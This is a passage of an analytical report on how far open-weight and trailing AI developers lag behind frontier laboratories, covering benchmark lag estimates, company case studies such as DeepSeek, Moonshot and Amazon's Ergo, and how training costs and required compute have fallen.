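Some errors make the gap look too large. AISI did not adjust its set-up to get the most out of each open-weight model, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty installation there can lower the scores without anyone noticing. These errors are probably smaller than the effect of tuning, but they could explain part of the difference between public and private tests.

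### Models that the leaders have not released

Nearly all these measurements count from a closed model's public release. Its developer has usually had the model for some time by then, so the measured lag is too short. According to Cloutier and colleagues, 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release.

Mythos Preview makes it possible to estimate the size of this error. Anthropic's employees had access to it from 24 February 2026 and selected outsiders from 7 April, but the public never got access. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is probably a smaller model derived from Mythos Preview, with additional safety training. Fable 5 has an ECI score of 160, and Mythos Preview an estimated 161. On Raschka's figures, an open-weight model had passed Fable 5 by 4 November at the latest, when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. That was five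 months after the public could use Fable 5, seven months after the first outsiders could use Mythos Preview, and more than eight months after Anthropic's employees could. The last figure is the least certain, because the employees may have started with an earlier version.

Laggards also finish their models before they publish them, which offsets some of this error. The remaining error is the difference between the two delays. American companies test their models for safety more thoroughly than Chinese ones do, and scaling01 thinks this alone could add about a month to the true lag. When a leader holds back a model because it is dangerous, the delay adds much more. The error is therefore likely to be largest for the capabilities that a slowdown would be meant to delay.

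In July scaling01 also forecast when particular companies would match Mythos Preview's score on the ECI. The central estimate for both Moonshot and Z.ai was late December 2026, between eight and nine months after Mythos Preview's limited release. Extrapolating from the best Chinese models as a group gave March 2027, eleven months after the release. Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to have beaten these forecasts by passing Fable 5 in November, but on a different index, where Chinese models may look stronger than they do on the ECI.

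### Is the gap closing?

The lag fell from more than a year to a few months between early 2023 and the summer of 2024. After that, the evidence conflicts on how large the lag was and even on whether it grew or shrank.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, took every open-weight model that beat all earlier ones on the Intelligence Index and measured its lag at release. It peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, fell as low as 2.2 months with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and stood at 3.4 months with GLM-5.2 in June. That looks like a gap that is closing. On the 17 benchmarks, however, the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

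Part of the conflict comes from judging old models by new tests. yaroslavvb used the 2026 version of the index for every model. Its agent tasks are so hard that older models score too low to be ranked reliably. DeepSeek V3 only equalled Claude 3 Opus on that index, which was then nearly ten months old. Cloutier and colleagues used tests from the time and found that DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o, a newer model. yaroslavvb's peak gap of 9.8 months is therefore probably too high, which makes the later improvement look bigger than it was.

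The increase in the estimated lag from three months to four, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as a slight widening, may not reflect a real change. The two estimates use different methods, and four months is well inside the interval around the first. In cybersecurity, the lag seemed to narrow in AISI's tests and was then six to seven months in Barry's, but the tests were different, so this doesn't show that the gap widened again.

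The gap in points rises and falls as each side releases models. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put it at 6 points on the Intelligence Index at the end of April. By 1 September it was 3 points on that index and 5 on the ECI, according to Mozilla. Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in its index, so the 6-point and 3-point figures are only roughly comparable.

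Forecasts that extend these trend lines may be unreliable. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* used the trend in the lag to predict that open-weight models would reach the frontier on that date. On that day, Raschka found the best of them 93 days behind. In Mozilla's figures, the task length of open-weight models was doubling every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5 months. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. In July, scaling01 found that the trend lines would cross in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index but never on the ECI.

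The lag seems to have been roughly stable since mid-2024. On public tests it has mostly been between two and six months, depending on who released a model last, and on private tests it is longer. The difference in capability can change even if the lag in months stays the same. If the frontier starts to advance twice as fast, open-weight models that stay four months behind will be twice as many points behind.

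### Laggards that keep their weights closed

Some developers that trail the leaders are closer to the frontier than the best open-weight model is. Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing the weights. It has an ECI score of 155.1 in the data behind Epoch AI's May estimate, a score the leaders had first passed about two months before its release. The open-weight GLM-5.1, which Z.ai released the day before Muse Spark, scored 149.9, a level OpenAI had reached eight months earlier with GPT-5. The scores are uncertain by several points, so both lags are approximate, but the developer closest behind the leaders that month was probably one that had not published its model's weights.

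Most private laggards are much further behind. Only 23 of the 324 open-weight models that yaroslavvb tracked were the best of their kind when they came out, so a typical publisher trails the leading open-weight models as well as the closed ones. Most of the leading open-weight developers are now Chinese. In the timeline of important releases in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), every model from 2023 comes from Meta or the French company Mistral, while nearly every model since December 2024 comes from China. A US start-up that wants to build on an American open-weight model has to begin with something like Ergo, which is about six months behind the frontier.

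## What have companies outside the leading laboratories built, and with what?

The few companies outside the leading laboratories that have stayed within about half a year of the frontier had different sources of money. DeepSeek was funded by a hedge fund, Moonshot by investors, and Amazon by its own business, which includes one of the world's largest cloud businesses. Other companies raised as much as Moonshot but are much further behind or have stopped training large models.

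### DeepSeek and the $5.6 million model

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded that uses machine learning to trade shares. High-Flyer had assembled about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the United States restricted their export to China in October 2022. DeepSeek therefore started with a large cluster, engineers who knew how to run it, and an owner who didn't need the company to sell anything soon.

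Its V3 model of December 2024 is a mixture of experts, as most large open-weight models now are. Such a model contains many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Training compute depends on the active parameters, so by the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It would have taken 18 times as much if all the parameters had been active.

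DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million in its technical report, and the figure became famous a month later, when R1 came out. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the 2.788 million chip-hours that training took by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia gave slower connections to comply with the export rules.

DeepSeek stated in the same report that this figure excludes its earlier research and its trial runs with different designs, methods and data. The figure also excludes salaries and, because it assumes the chips were rented, the cost of buying them. It does not cover R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further. DeepSeek later put the cost of that further training at $294,000, again at rental prices.

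SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, nearly 300 times the widely quoted figure for training V3. Those servers also supported other research, other models and paying customers, so V3 accounts for only part of that spending. A skilled team that already knew exactly what to do could repeat V3's final training run for roughly the smaller figure. Becoming such a team would cost closer to the larger one, and a new laggard would have to pay that unless it could copy most of the method.

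DeepSeek had a small staff: V3 lists about 200 contributors, including people who labelled data or handled business matters. The company depended on Nvidia for chips and, for the R1 models, on the example of OpenAI's o1 and on Meta's Llama. V3 matched GPT-4o about seven months after GPT-4o's release. In April 2026, V4 Pro was a little over two months behind the frontier on an index that favours programming. DeepSeek also published its designs in detail, which helped Moonshot.

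### Moonshot AI and Kimi K3

Yang Zhilin, a computer scientist who trained in Beijing and Pittsburgh, founded Moonshot in 2023. No hedge fund financed it, but in February 2024 the Chinese technology company Alibaba led an investment of about $1 billion. At the end of 2025 Yang told employees that the company held more than 10 billion yuan, or about $1.4 billion, in cash. It had a few hundred employees.

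Moonshot released Kimi K2, its first model with a trillion parameters, in July 2025. According to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), 32 billion of the parameters are active at a time, and the company pretrained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than V3 required.

K2's layout closely follows that of V3, a model from a Chinese competitor. Moonshot also borrowed its optimiser, the rule that turns each prediction error into changes to the parameters. It started with Muon, which the American researcher Keller Jordan published in 2024. Muon gets more improvement out of each token but can make a very large run unstable, so Moonshot added a step that stops some of the model's internal values from growing too large. It reported that pretraining finished without a single loss spike, a sudden jump in error that can waste days of computing.

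Kimi K3 followed a year later. Moonshot announced it on the Kimi website as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* describes the main changes. One reduces the memory and computation that the model needs for long inputs. Another lets each layer of the network choose which earlier layers to draw on, where older designs add them all up equally. K3 also uses a smaller share of its experts at a time. Moonshot said that the same improvement would have taken about 2.5 times as much compute with the predecessor's design, training methods and data. This is the company's own measurement. At launch it disclosed neither the number of active parameters nor the training data, so outsiders could not repeat for K3 the calculation that works for K2.

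Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a further-trained version of K3, not a new base model. It scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that no open-weight model had scored so highly against the frontier before, and that K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Moonshot can apparently charge some customers as much as a leading laboratory does.

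K3.1 Pro came three months after K3 and required no new pretraining, so a limit on pretraining loss would not have prevented it.

### Amazon's Ergo

Amazon published Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active, on 1 December 2026. Amazon's cloud platform already offered more than 100 open-weight models, but Ergo is the first that the company built from scratch, according to *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (Gillin, 2026). Anyone may run, modify and redistribute it for free, subject to an acceptable-use policy. Peter DeSantis, a senior Amazon executive, said it was slightly worse than the newest closed models but better than the best ones of a few months earlier.

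Amazon had been releasing its own Nova models since 2024 when it began building a new model "production line". The first product of that line, Ergo, is the best American open-weight model, and it came out about 11 months after the work began, according to Amazon's technology chief, Matt Wood, in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026).

Amazon can afford to give Ergo away because it earns money when customers run the model on its computers. It also designs its own Trainium chips, which run Ergo at more than 400 tokens a second. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models too, so it profits whether customers choose those frontier models or the cheaper Ergo.

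Amazon (2026) tested Ergo on tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of the training data. On software engineering, Ergo completed 65.4 per cent of the tasks, compared with 58.6 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 55.3 for OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and 85.3 for Claude Opus 5.5. The gap was much wider on very long tasks, where Ergo completed 20.5 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 completed 72.6. Amazon chose these tasks and built Ergo for this sort of work, so Ergo's lead over Kimi is weak evidence that it is the better model, and Kimi does better on most of the public tests that Amazon reports. Amazon had no reason to exaggerate the gap between Ergo and Anthropic's models, so that result is easier to believe.

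### Ai2, a non-profit

The Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, is a non-profit in Seattle that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised it $152 million over five years, or about $30 million a year, for open models.

In November 2025 Ai2 published Olmo 3, whose largest version has 32 billion parameters, all of them active. Ai2 trained it on about 6 trillion tokens, which takes a little over 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what V3 or K2 needed. Ai2 estimated that the computing cost $2.75 million, based on 1,024 H100 chips running for about eight weeks at $2 per chip-hour. In Ai2's own comparison, Olmo 3 came close to Qwen 3 32B, a model of the same size that Alibaba had released seven months earlier. That model was already well short of the frontier, so Olmo 3 was much more than seven months behind the leaders.

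Ai2's work matters to other laggards mostly because it publishes its training data, code and intermediate versions of the model alongside the weights, so a newcomer can learn how to train a language model instead of just using one. But even Ai2 relied on a larger company. In one stage of training, it trained Olmo to prefer answers from Qwen 3 32B over worse answers from a tiny Qwen model.

### Two laboratories founded by former staff of the leaders

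Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in February 2025. By July it had raised about $2 billion, though it did not yet have a product. Some of its best-known people left soon afterwards, including two co-founders who returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes the company's first model, released that July. The model has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, and the company pretrained it from scratch on 45 trillion tokens. This took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times the compute used for V3 or K2. According to Constantin's *Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026), the company admitted that Inkling was not the best model available and offered it as a base for businesses to customise.

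Thinking Machines Lab's next model, Inkling 2 Small, was smaller but much better. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports a score of 31 on the Intelligence Index. K3.1 Pro had scored 55 two weeks earlier, though the comparison is a little unfair because Inkling 2 Small has only 17 billion active parameters. Thinking Machines first offered the model only on its own service and planned to publish the weights a week later, after outsiders had tested the model's safety. A developer that trails the leaders and publishes its weights can still be careful, which counts against assuming that its models would always be more dangerous than theirs.

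Reflection AI, founded in 2024 by two former Google DeepMind researchers, raised about $2 billion in October 2025. By the time it unveiled its first open model, Beam, it had billion-dollar computing agreements and deals with several US government agencies (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). Reflection published the weights of the 501-billion-parameter model on 16 October 2026, a day after Meta published the larger Muse Spark Open. Neither model matched the top Chinese models on a common test of agents, by the companies' own figures (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*).

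Reflection markets Beam as completing tasks in fewer tokens, and therefore at lower cost. Many businesses would prefer a cheaper model to the most capable one. Some trailing companies may therefore never try to reach the capabilities that a slowdown would delay, although their published weights could still help others reach them.

### Physical Superintelligence, which borrowed a leader's model

In November 2026 a start-up called Physical Superintelligence, or PSI, used a model from one of the leading laboratories to achieve a frontier result in mathematics, a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed the conjecture in 2009.

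The conjecture concerns polynomials that take any number of bits as input and always give a value between 0 and 1. Let *d* be the polynomial's degree and *v* the variance of its value across all inputs. The influence of a bit is the average squared change in the value when that bit flips. The conjecture is that some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of *v*/*d*, however many bits there are. Aaronson and Ambainis had shown that, if this is true, a quantum computer answering yes-or-no questions about random inputs cannot manage with exponentially fewer looks at the input than an ordinary computer. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says that the proof rules out a class of quantum speed-ups that most researchers already doubted.

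According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company ran several copies of a non-public Anthropic model inside its own research system, on its own infrastructure. The system produced a complete proof on the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it, and the system then improved the result twice. Mathematics suits this approach because Lean can reject a false proof without a human reading it. A start-up using the same approach to design a drug or a better chip would still need experiments.

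If Anthropic stopped training new models but let PSI keep the one it has, PSI could keep improving its research system and solving problems, probably with diminishing returns. If Anthropic withdrew the model, PSI would immediately lose its best tool and have to use something public, such as K3.1 Pro. A slowdown could therefore restrain a company like PSI without any law or agreement that named it, which is not true of Moonshot or Amazon. A pact that only delayed public releases would leave a gap, because PSI had access to this Anthropic model when the public did not.

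### Companies that gave up or fell behind

Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 from Microsoft, Nvidia and several billionaires. Later that year it trained Inflection-2 on 5,000 H100 chips with about 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the compute used for Inkling nearly three years later. In March 2024 it said that its next model nearly matched GPT-4, then a year old, using 40 per cent as much training compute. That month Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff, and Inflection turned to selling services to businesses.

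Within months, two other American start-ups also lost their founders to larger companies. Adept had raised more than $400 million to build agents before Amazon hired its founders in June 2024. Adept said that if it had continued building its own large models, it would have had to devote too much attention to raising money. In August, Google rehired the founders of Character.AI, a chatbot company, which then said it would make more use of other developers' models.

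Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google's business in China, founded 01.AI there in 2023, and investors valued it at more than $1 billion within eight months. By early 2025 it had stopped training the largest models and was selling services built on DeepSeek's.

These companies had enough skill to train good models. They stopped because each new generation from the leaders made their last model outdated, and they had to raise money again to replace it. If the leaders slowed down, a good model would stay competitive for longer, and investors might be more willing to pay for one. The failures are strong evidence that racing the leaders is hard, but weaker evidence about how hard it would be to catch them after they slowed down.

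Rich companies can also fall behind, but they can try again. Meta caught up with the leaders in 2024, but its Llama 4 models disappointed users in April 2025, and it never released the largest of them. That June it spent $14.3 billion on a stake in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive to lead a new laboratory. Ten months later, Meta's closed model Muse Spark was about two months behind the frontier. Amazon took about as long to produce Ergo. A very large company that decides to catch up may therefore need less than a year to get within a few months of leaders that are still racing.

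### How much did money matter?

Amazon compared Ergo with most of the models above, and with Mistral's and Nvidia's, on two public benchmarks that distinguish well between the models. DeepSWE tests software engineering, and FrontierML tests machine-learning work.

| Model | Money behind it | DeepSWE | FrontierML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed, for comparison) | Anthropic, a leader | 75.2 | 53.5 |
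| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot: about $1.4 billion in cash at the end of 2025 | 77.9 | 29.6 |
| Ergo | Amazon's own revenue | 74.2 | 24.5 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines: about $2 billion in its first round | 67.3 | 8.8 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral: €1.7 billion in a 2025 round | 59.1 | 12.7 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta's own revenue | 56.6 | 2.3 |
| Beam | Reflection: about $2 billion in a 2025 round | 42.0 | 4.1 |
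| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia's own revenue | 3.7 | 0.0 |

Amazon ran most of these tests itself, and some of the models are older or smaller than others, so small differences mean little. But money doesn't determine the ranking. Moonshot beat three much richer companies, and Nvidia, which sells chips to almost every other company in the table, came last.

The best open-weight models match Fable 5.2 on ordinary programming. On machine-learning work, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores little more than half as much as Fable 5.2, and most of the others score less than a quarter as much. If a slowdown is meant to delay the automation of AI research, the machine-learning scores are more relevant, and only Moonshot and Amazon appear to be anywhere near the frontier on that work.

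DeepSeek, Moonshot and Amazon had each trained earlier generations of large models before the ones that brought them close to the leaders. Thinking Machines and Reflection had experienced people but published their first large models only in 2026. An organisation's own experience seems to matter more than the size of the final training run, since Inkling used over three times as much compute as K2 and came out a year later. The improvement from Inkling to Inkling 2 Small took less than four months, so the disadvantage of inexperience may not last.

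The final training run is also a small part of a laboratory's spending. If Thinking Machines had paid DeepSeek's price per operation, pretraining Inkling would have cost about $18 million, less than one per cent of what the company had raised. Laboratories spend most of the rest of their money on experiments, staff, data, further training and running models for customers. A donor who could pay for one large training run would therefore still be far from able to fund a laboratory like Moonshot. Ai2's grant of $30 million a year would more than cover a run like Inkling's, but Moonshot had nearly fifty times that amount in the bank before it released K3.

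## What does it cost to train a model near the frontier, and how fast is that cost falling?

The newest frontier model has cost more to train almost every year, but a model that matches the previous year's best has cost less to train than that one did. In a slowdown, private developers behind the frontier would care mostly about the cost of matching existing models, since the leaders would be holding the frontier still or moving it slowly.

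### How to estimate the cost of a training run

The rental cost of a training run is

cost = C / (3,600 × P × u) × r,

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the chip's peak speed in operations per second, u is the utilisation (the share of that peak the chip achieves in practice) and r is the price of renting one chip for an hour. The 3,600 converts seconds into hours. Utilisation is well below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

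A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on Nvidia's H100 chips would cost about $140 million to $210 million, at $2 to $3 per chip-hour. Each H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40 per cent utilisation, it does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the run takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 100 days on about 29,000 chips.

Published training budgets give similar estimates when scaled up to 10²⁶ FLOP. DeepSeek's V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and cost $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is thirty times as large, so it would cost about $170 million at the same efficiency. Ai2's budget for Olmo 3 scales to about $240 million, because Ai2 got fewer operations out of each chip-hour. Both figures may be a little low, because larger clusters break down more often and neither developer has reported a run anywhere near that size.

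The price of a one-year H100 rental rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to demand for Claude and for open-weight models, and to newly funded laboratories looking for chips. On 10 October 2026, IntuitionLabs found list prices of $3.99 an hour at the cloud companies Lambda and Runpod, and $5.97 for blocks of time bought in advance from Amazon. The example run would cost about $280 million at $3.99 an hour and $415 million at $5.97.

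But the cost of a training run also depends on how much computation each chip does in an hour. In November, Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* put the median on-demand price of the newest generation of chips at $5.45 an hour. That generation includes Nvidia's B200, which does a little more than twice as many operations a second as an H100. If a B200 rents at the median price and achieves the same utilisation, the run would cost about $170 million.

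List prices are also a poor guide to the cost of an order this size. On-demand capacity had sold out by March, and anyone who needs 29,000 chips for three months will probably sign a long contract or buy them. For late 2026, $2 to $4 per H100-hour seems a fair range, so a 10²⁶ FLOP run would cost about $140 million to $280 million.

### The frontier has become more expensive

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of four to six. The cost has grown more slowly because each operation has become cheaper. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) draws on a 2024 study of training costs to say that the cost of training a frontier model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At those rates, if a frontier run costs $200 million, one two years later would cost between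 $800 million and $2.5 billion.

The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It would have cost about $700 million by the formula if xAI had rented chips at $2 an hour each, but xAI uses its own.

The leaders' total spending on compute has grown at a similar rate or faster. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year from a larger base. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026.

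A start-up with $2 billion can't match that spending, but it may not need to if the cost of reaching an existing capability falls quickly enough.

### A fixed capability has become cheaper

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C FLOP today will take C/gᵗ FLOP after t years. The table starts with a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and keeps the rental price constant.

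| Yearly fall in required compute | Compute needed after two years | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 to $3 an hour | Time for cost to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.7 million | $15–23 million | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.9 million | $4–6 million | 15 months |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP | 19,000 | $40,000–60,000 | 7 months |

The last column shows how long a developer with a tenth of a leader's training budget would have to wait before it could afford the same capability. This assumes that the developer knows the improved methods, which it may not.

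If the cost of the run falls threefold a year, a well-funded start-up could pay for it in two years. If it falls sixfold a year, a non-profit the size of Ai2 could too. If it falls sixtyfold a year, the run would by then cost about as much as a new car. The rate of decline therefore matters far more than the rental price, and researchers' estimates of that rate differ by a factor of twenty.

### How fast does the required compute fall?

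Published estimates of the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a given model range from 3-fold to 60-fold, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). They differ partly because of the choice of dates. Outsiders usually estimate that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V2, which caught up about 14 months after GPT-4's release, used 21 billion active parameters and 8.1 trillion tokens, or about 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth as much. A twentyfold fall in 14 months is 13-fold a year. But OpenAI finished training GPT-4 seven months before releasing it, and counting from then, the same fall took 21 months, which is 5.5-fold a year.

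Estimates of progress also depend on how researchers measure performance. Some compare how well models predict text, which probably understates progress because it leaves out everything developers do after pretraining. Others compare benchmark scores, which include those later improvements but tend to overstate progress. Newer models are more likely to have been trained on the test questions or very similar ones. Many also reason at length before answering, which moves part of the cost from training to running the model.

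*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models and benchmarks on a single scale, the approach behind the ECI, without assuming in advance how capability grows with time or compute. It estimates a gain of about sixfold a year, which is a reasonable central figure, though it still relies on benchmarks. Moonshot measured a smaller gain of 2.5-fold between its K2 and K3 models, which came out a year apart.

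Claims that AI has become hundreds of times cheaper usually concern the price of using a model. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model with a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the ability. This saves money for a model's users but does not reduce the cost of training one by the same factor.

Progress has also been uneven, which averages don't show. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* singles out the switch in 2017 and 2018 from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, to the transformer. Another large gain came in 2022, when developers corrected a rule that had led them to put too much of their compute into extra parameters and too little into extra text.

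The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run, as do the benefits of other improvements. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture of experts saves only about 10 per cent at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. A rate measured on large models may therefore overstate how quickly the cost of training small ones falls. A laboratory that can run only small experiments may also reject an idea that would have worked at full size.

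Barnett considers the possibility that a single consumer chip could eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model, and rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. An H100 running for a year at 40 per cent utilisation does about 1.3 × 10²² operations. If the required compute started at 10²⁶ FLOP, it would fall to that level in about eight years if it shrank threefold a year, or about five years if it shrank sixfold. This assumes that researchers keep finding improvements at the same pace and that the required compute can fall that far, though nobody knows what the minimum is.

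### How much of the progress comes from compute?

If better methods alone could keep a developer near the frontier, a shortage of chips would not hold laggards back much. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the contributions of compute and method, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, corrected for lucky guesses. With y as the corrected score, their equation is

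ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀ C + period + company + model.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The coefficient of 0.79 means that a model that scores 50 per cent would reach about 69 per cent with ten times the compute. The period term captures methods that spread across the whole field, the company term captures a developer's lasting advantage, or "secret sauce", and the model term captures whatever remains.

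Mertens and colleagues convert each of these effects into an equivalent increase in compute. An effect of size d is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(d/0.79). Models from the last period have an effect of 0.69 compared with those from the first, so the shared improvement in methods was equivalent to using 7.5 times as much compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the rate is roughly 3.5-fold a year. That rate is very uncertain, because in the equation the whole gain occurs between the first and second periods and none between the second and third.

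Compute accounts for most of the performance of frontier models. The best model in the first period, Llama 2 70B, scored 30 per cent, and compute accounts for 77 per cent of its performance. The best in the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85 per cent, and compute accounts for 88 per cent of its performance. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without superior access to compute.

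Their compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times the largest run known to Epoch AI. If the true figure was 5 × 10²⁶, compute grew about 630-fold between the two models instead of 5,000-fold. With the same coefficient, that growth would still explain nearly nine tenths of the improvement. The main result also holds when the researchers leave such estimates out.

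Below the frontier, methods mattered much more. Microsoft ranked highest, getting 60.5 times as much out of its compute as small developers did. DeepSeek got only 2.3 times as much, which is surprising for a company known for efficiency, but the data exclude reasoning models such as R1. The company figures also include gains from training small models on a larger model's answers, which makes a company look efficient even though somebody had to pay for the larger model. Even within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from their compute as models at the 10th.

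The compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell most at a modest level, a corrected score of 15 per cent. Among major developers, the compute needed for that score fell 50-fold over roughly two years, or about sevenfold a year. Mertens and colleagues also report a fall of close to 8,000-fold when they include small developers, but they don't show the details.

Neither number reliably indicates the cost of training a model from scratch. The 50-fold fall is measured from a 2023 Google model to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining the smaller model on 94 billion tokens. The compute attributed to Minitron matches the retraining alone and leaves out the compute used to train the original model. A developer behind the frontier could do something similar with an open-weight model, but would still depend on someone else's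 large training run.

### Anthropic's disclosure

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed information that leading developers normally keep secret. It reported that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Kaplan wrote that public estimates had usually been too high and that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capability. Kaplan still described compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

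backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes the statement that many models used "considerably less" and relays a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. By the formula, then, the complete final training of most of these models would have cost less than $140 million to $280 million at late-2026 rental prices.

This is consistent with an earlier disclosure by Anthropic, which told the business professor Ethan Mollick in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison, 2025). At $2 per chip-hour, $30 million pays for about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic added that its future models would be much bigger.

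Kaplan's statement covers most of the Claude models, but not all. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that it leaves open whether Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, and probably Opus 5.5, used more compute. He considers 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5 and guesses that the pretraining run Anthropic postponed to January might take 1.5 × 10²⁷. At $2 to $4 an hour, Fable 5 would cost $420 million to $830 million and the postponed run $2 billion to $4 billion. These are an outsider's guesses, and Nesov now thinks his earlier estimates for the Opus models were too high. But a slowdown would be meant to delay the strongest models, so these exceptions matter more than the typical Claude model.

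The disclosure seems to contradict the finding that compute drives the frontier. One possible explanation is that the data of Mertens and colleagues end in March 2025 and leave out ten reasoning models, including o1. When the researchers add those models, progress at the frontier depends less on scale, although scale remains the largest factor. Since March 2025, developers have also put far more effort into training after pretraining. Anthropic may also train more efficiently than its competitors. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish believes it does, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), but he acknowledges that Anthropic cannot see their figures.

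Moonshot and Thinking Machines have each had enough money to pay for several training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the price of the final run does not exclude them. (A law triggered only at 10²⁶ FLOP would miss many strong models.) But a developer that bought as much compute as Anthropic used would not get the same model without Anthropic's methods and data, which Anthropic developed with a research budget many times larger than the cost of the run.

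### What the final run leaves out

Compute was Anthropic's largest operating expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6 billion, according to the company's prospectus (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). By You's figures, a 10²⁶ FLOP run in the third quarter would have cost less than 3 per cent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure that quarter.

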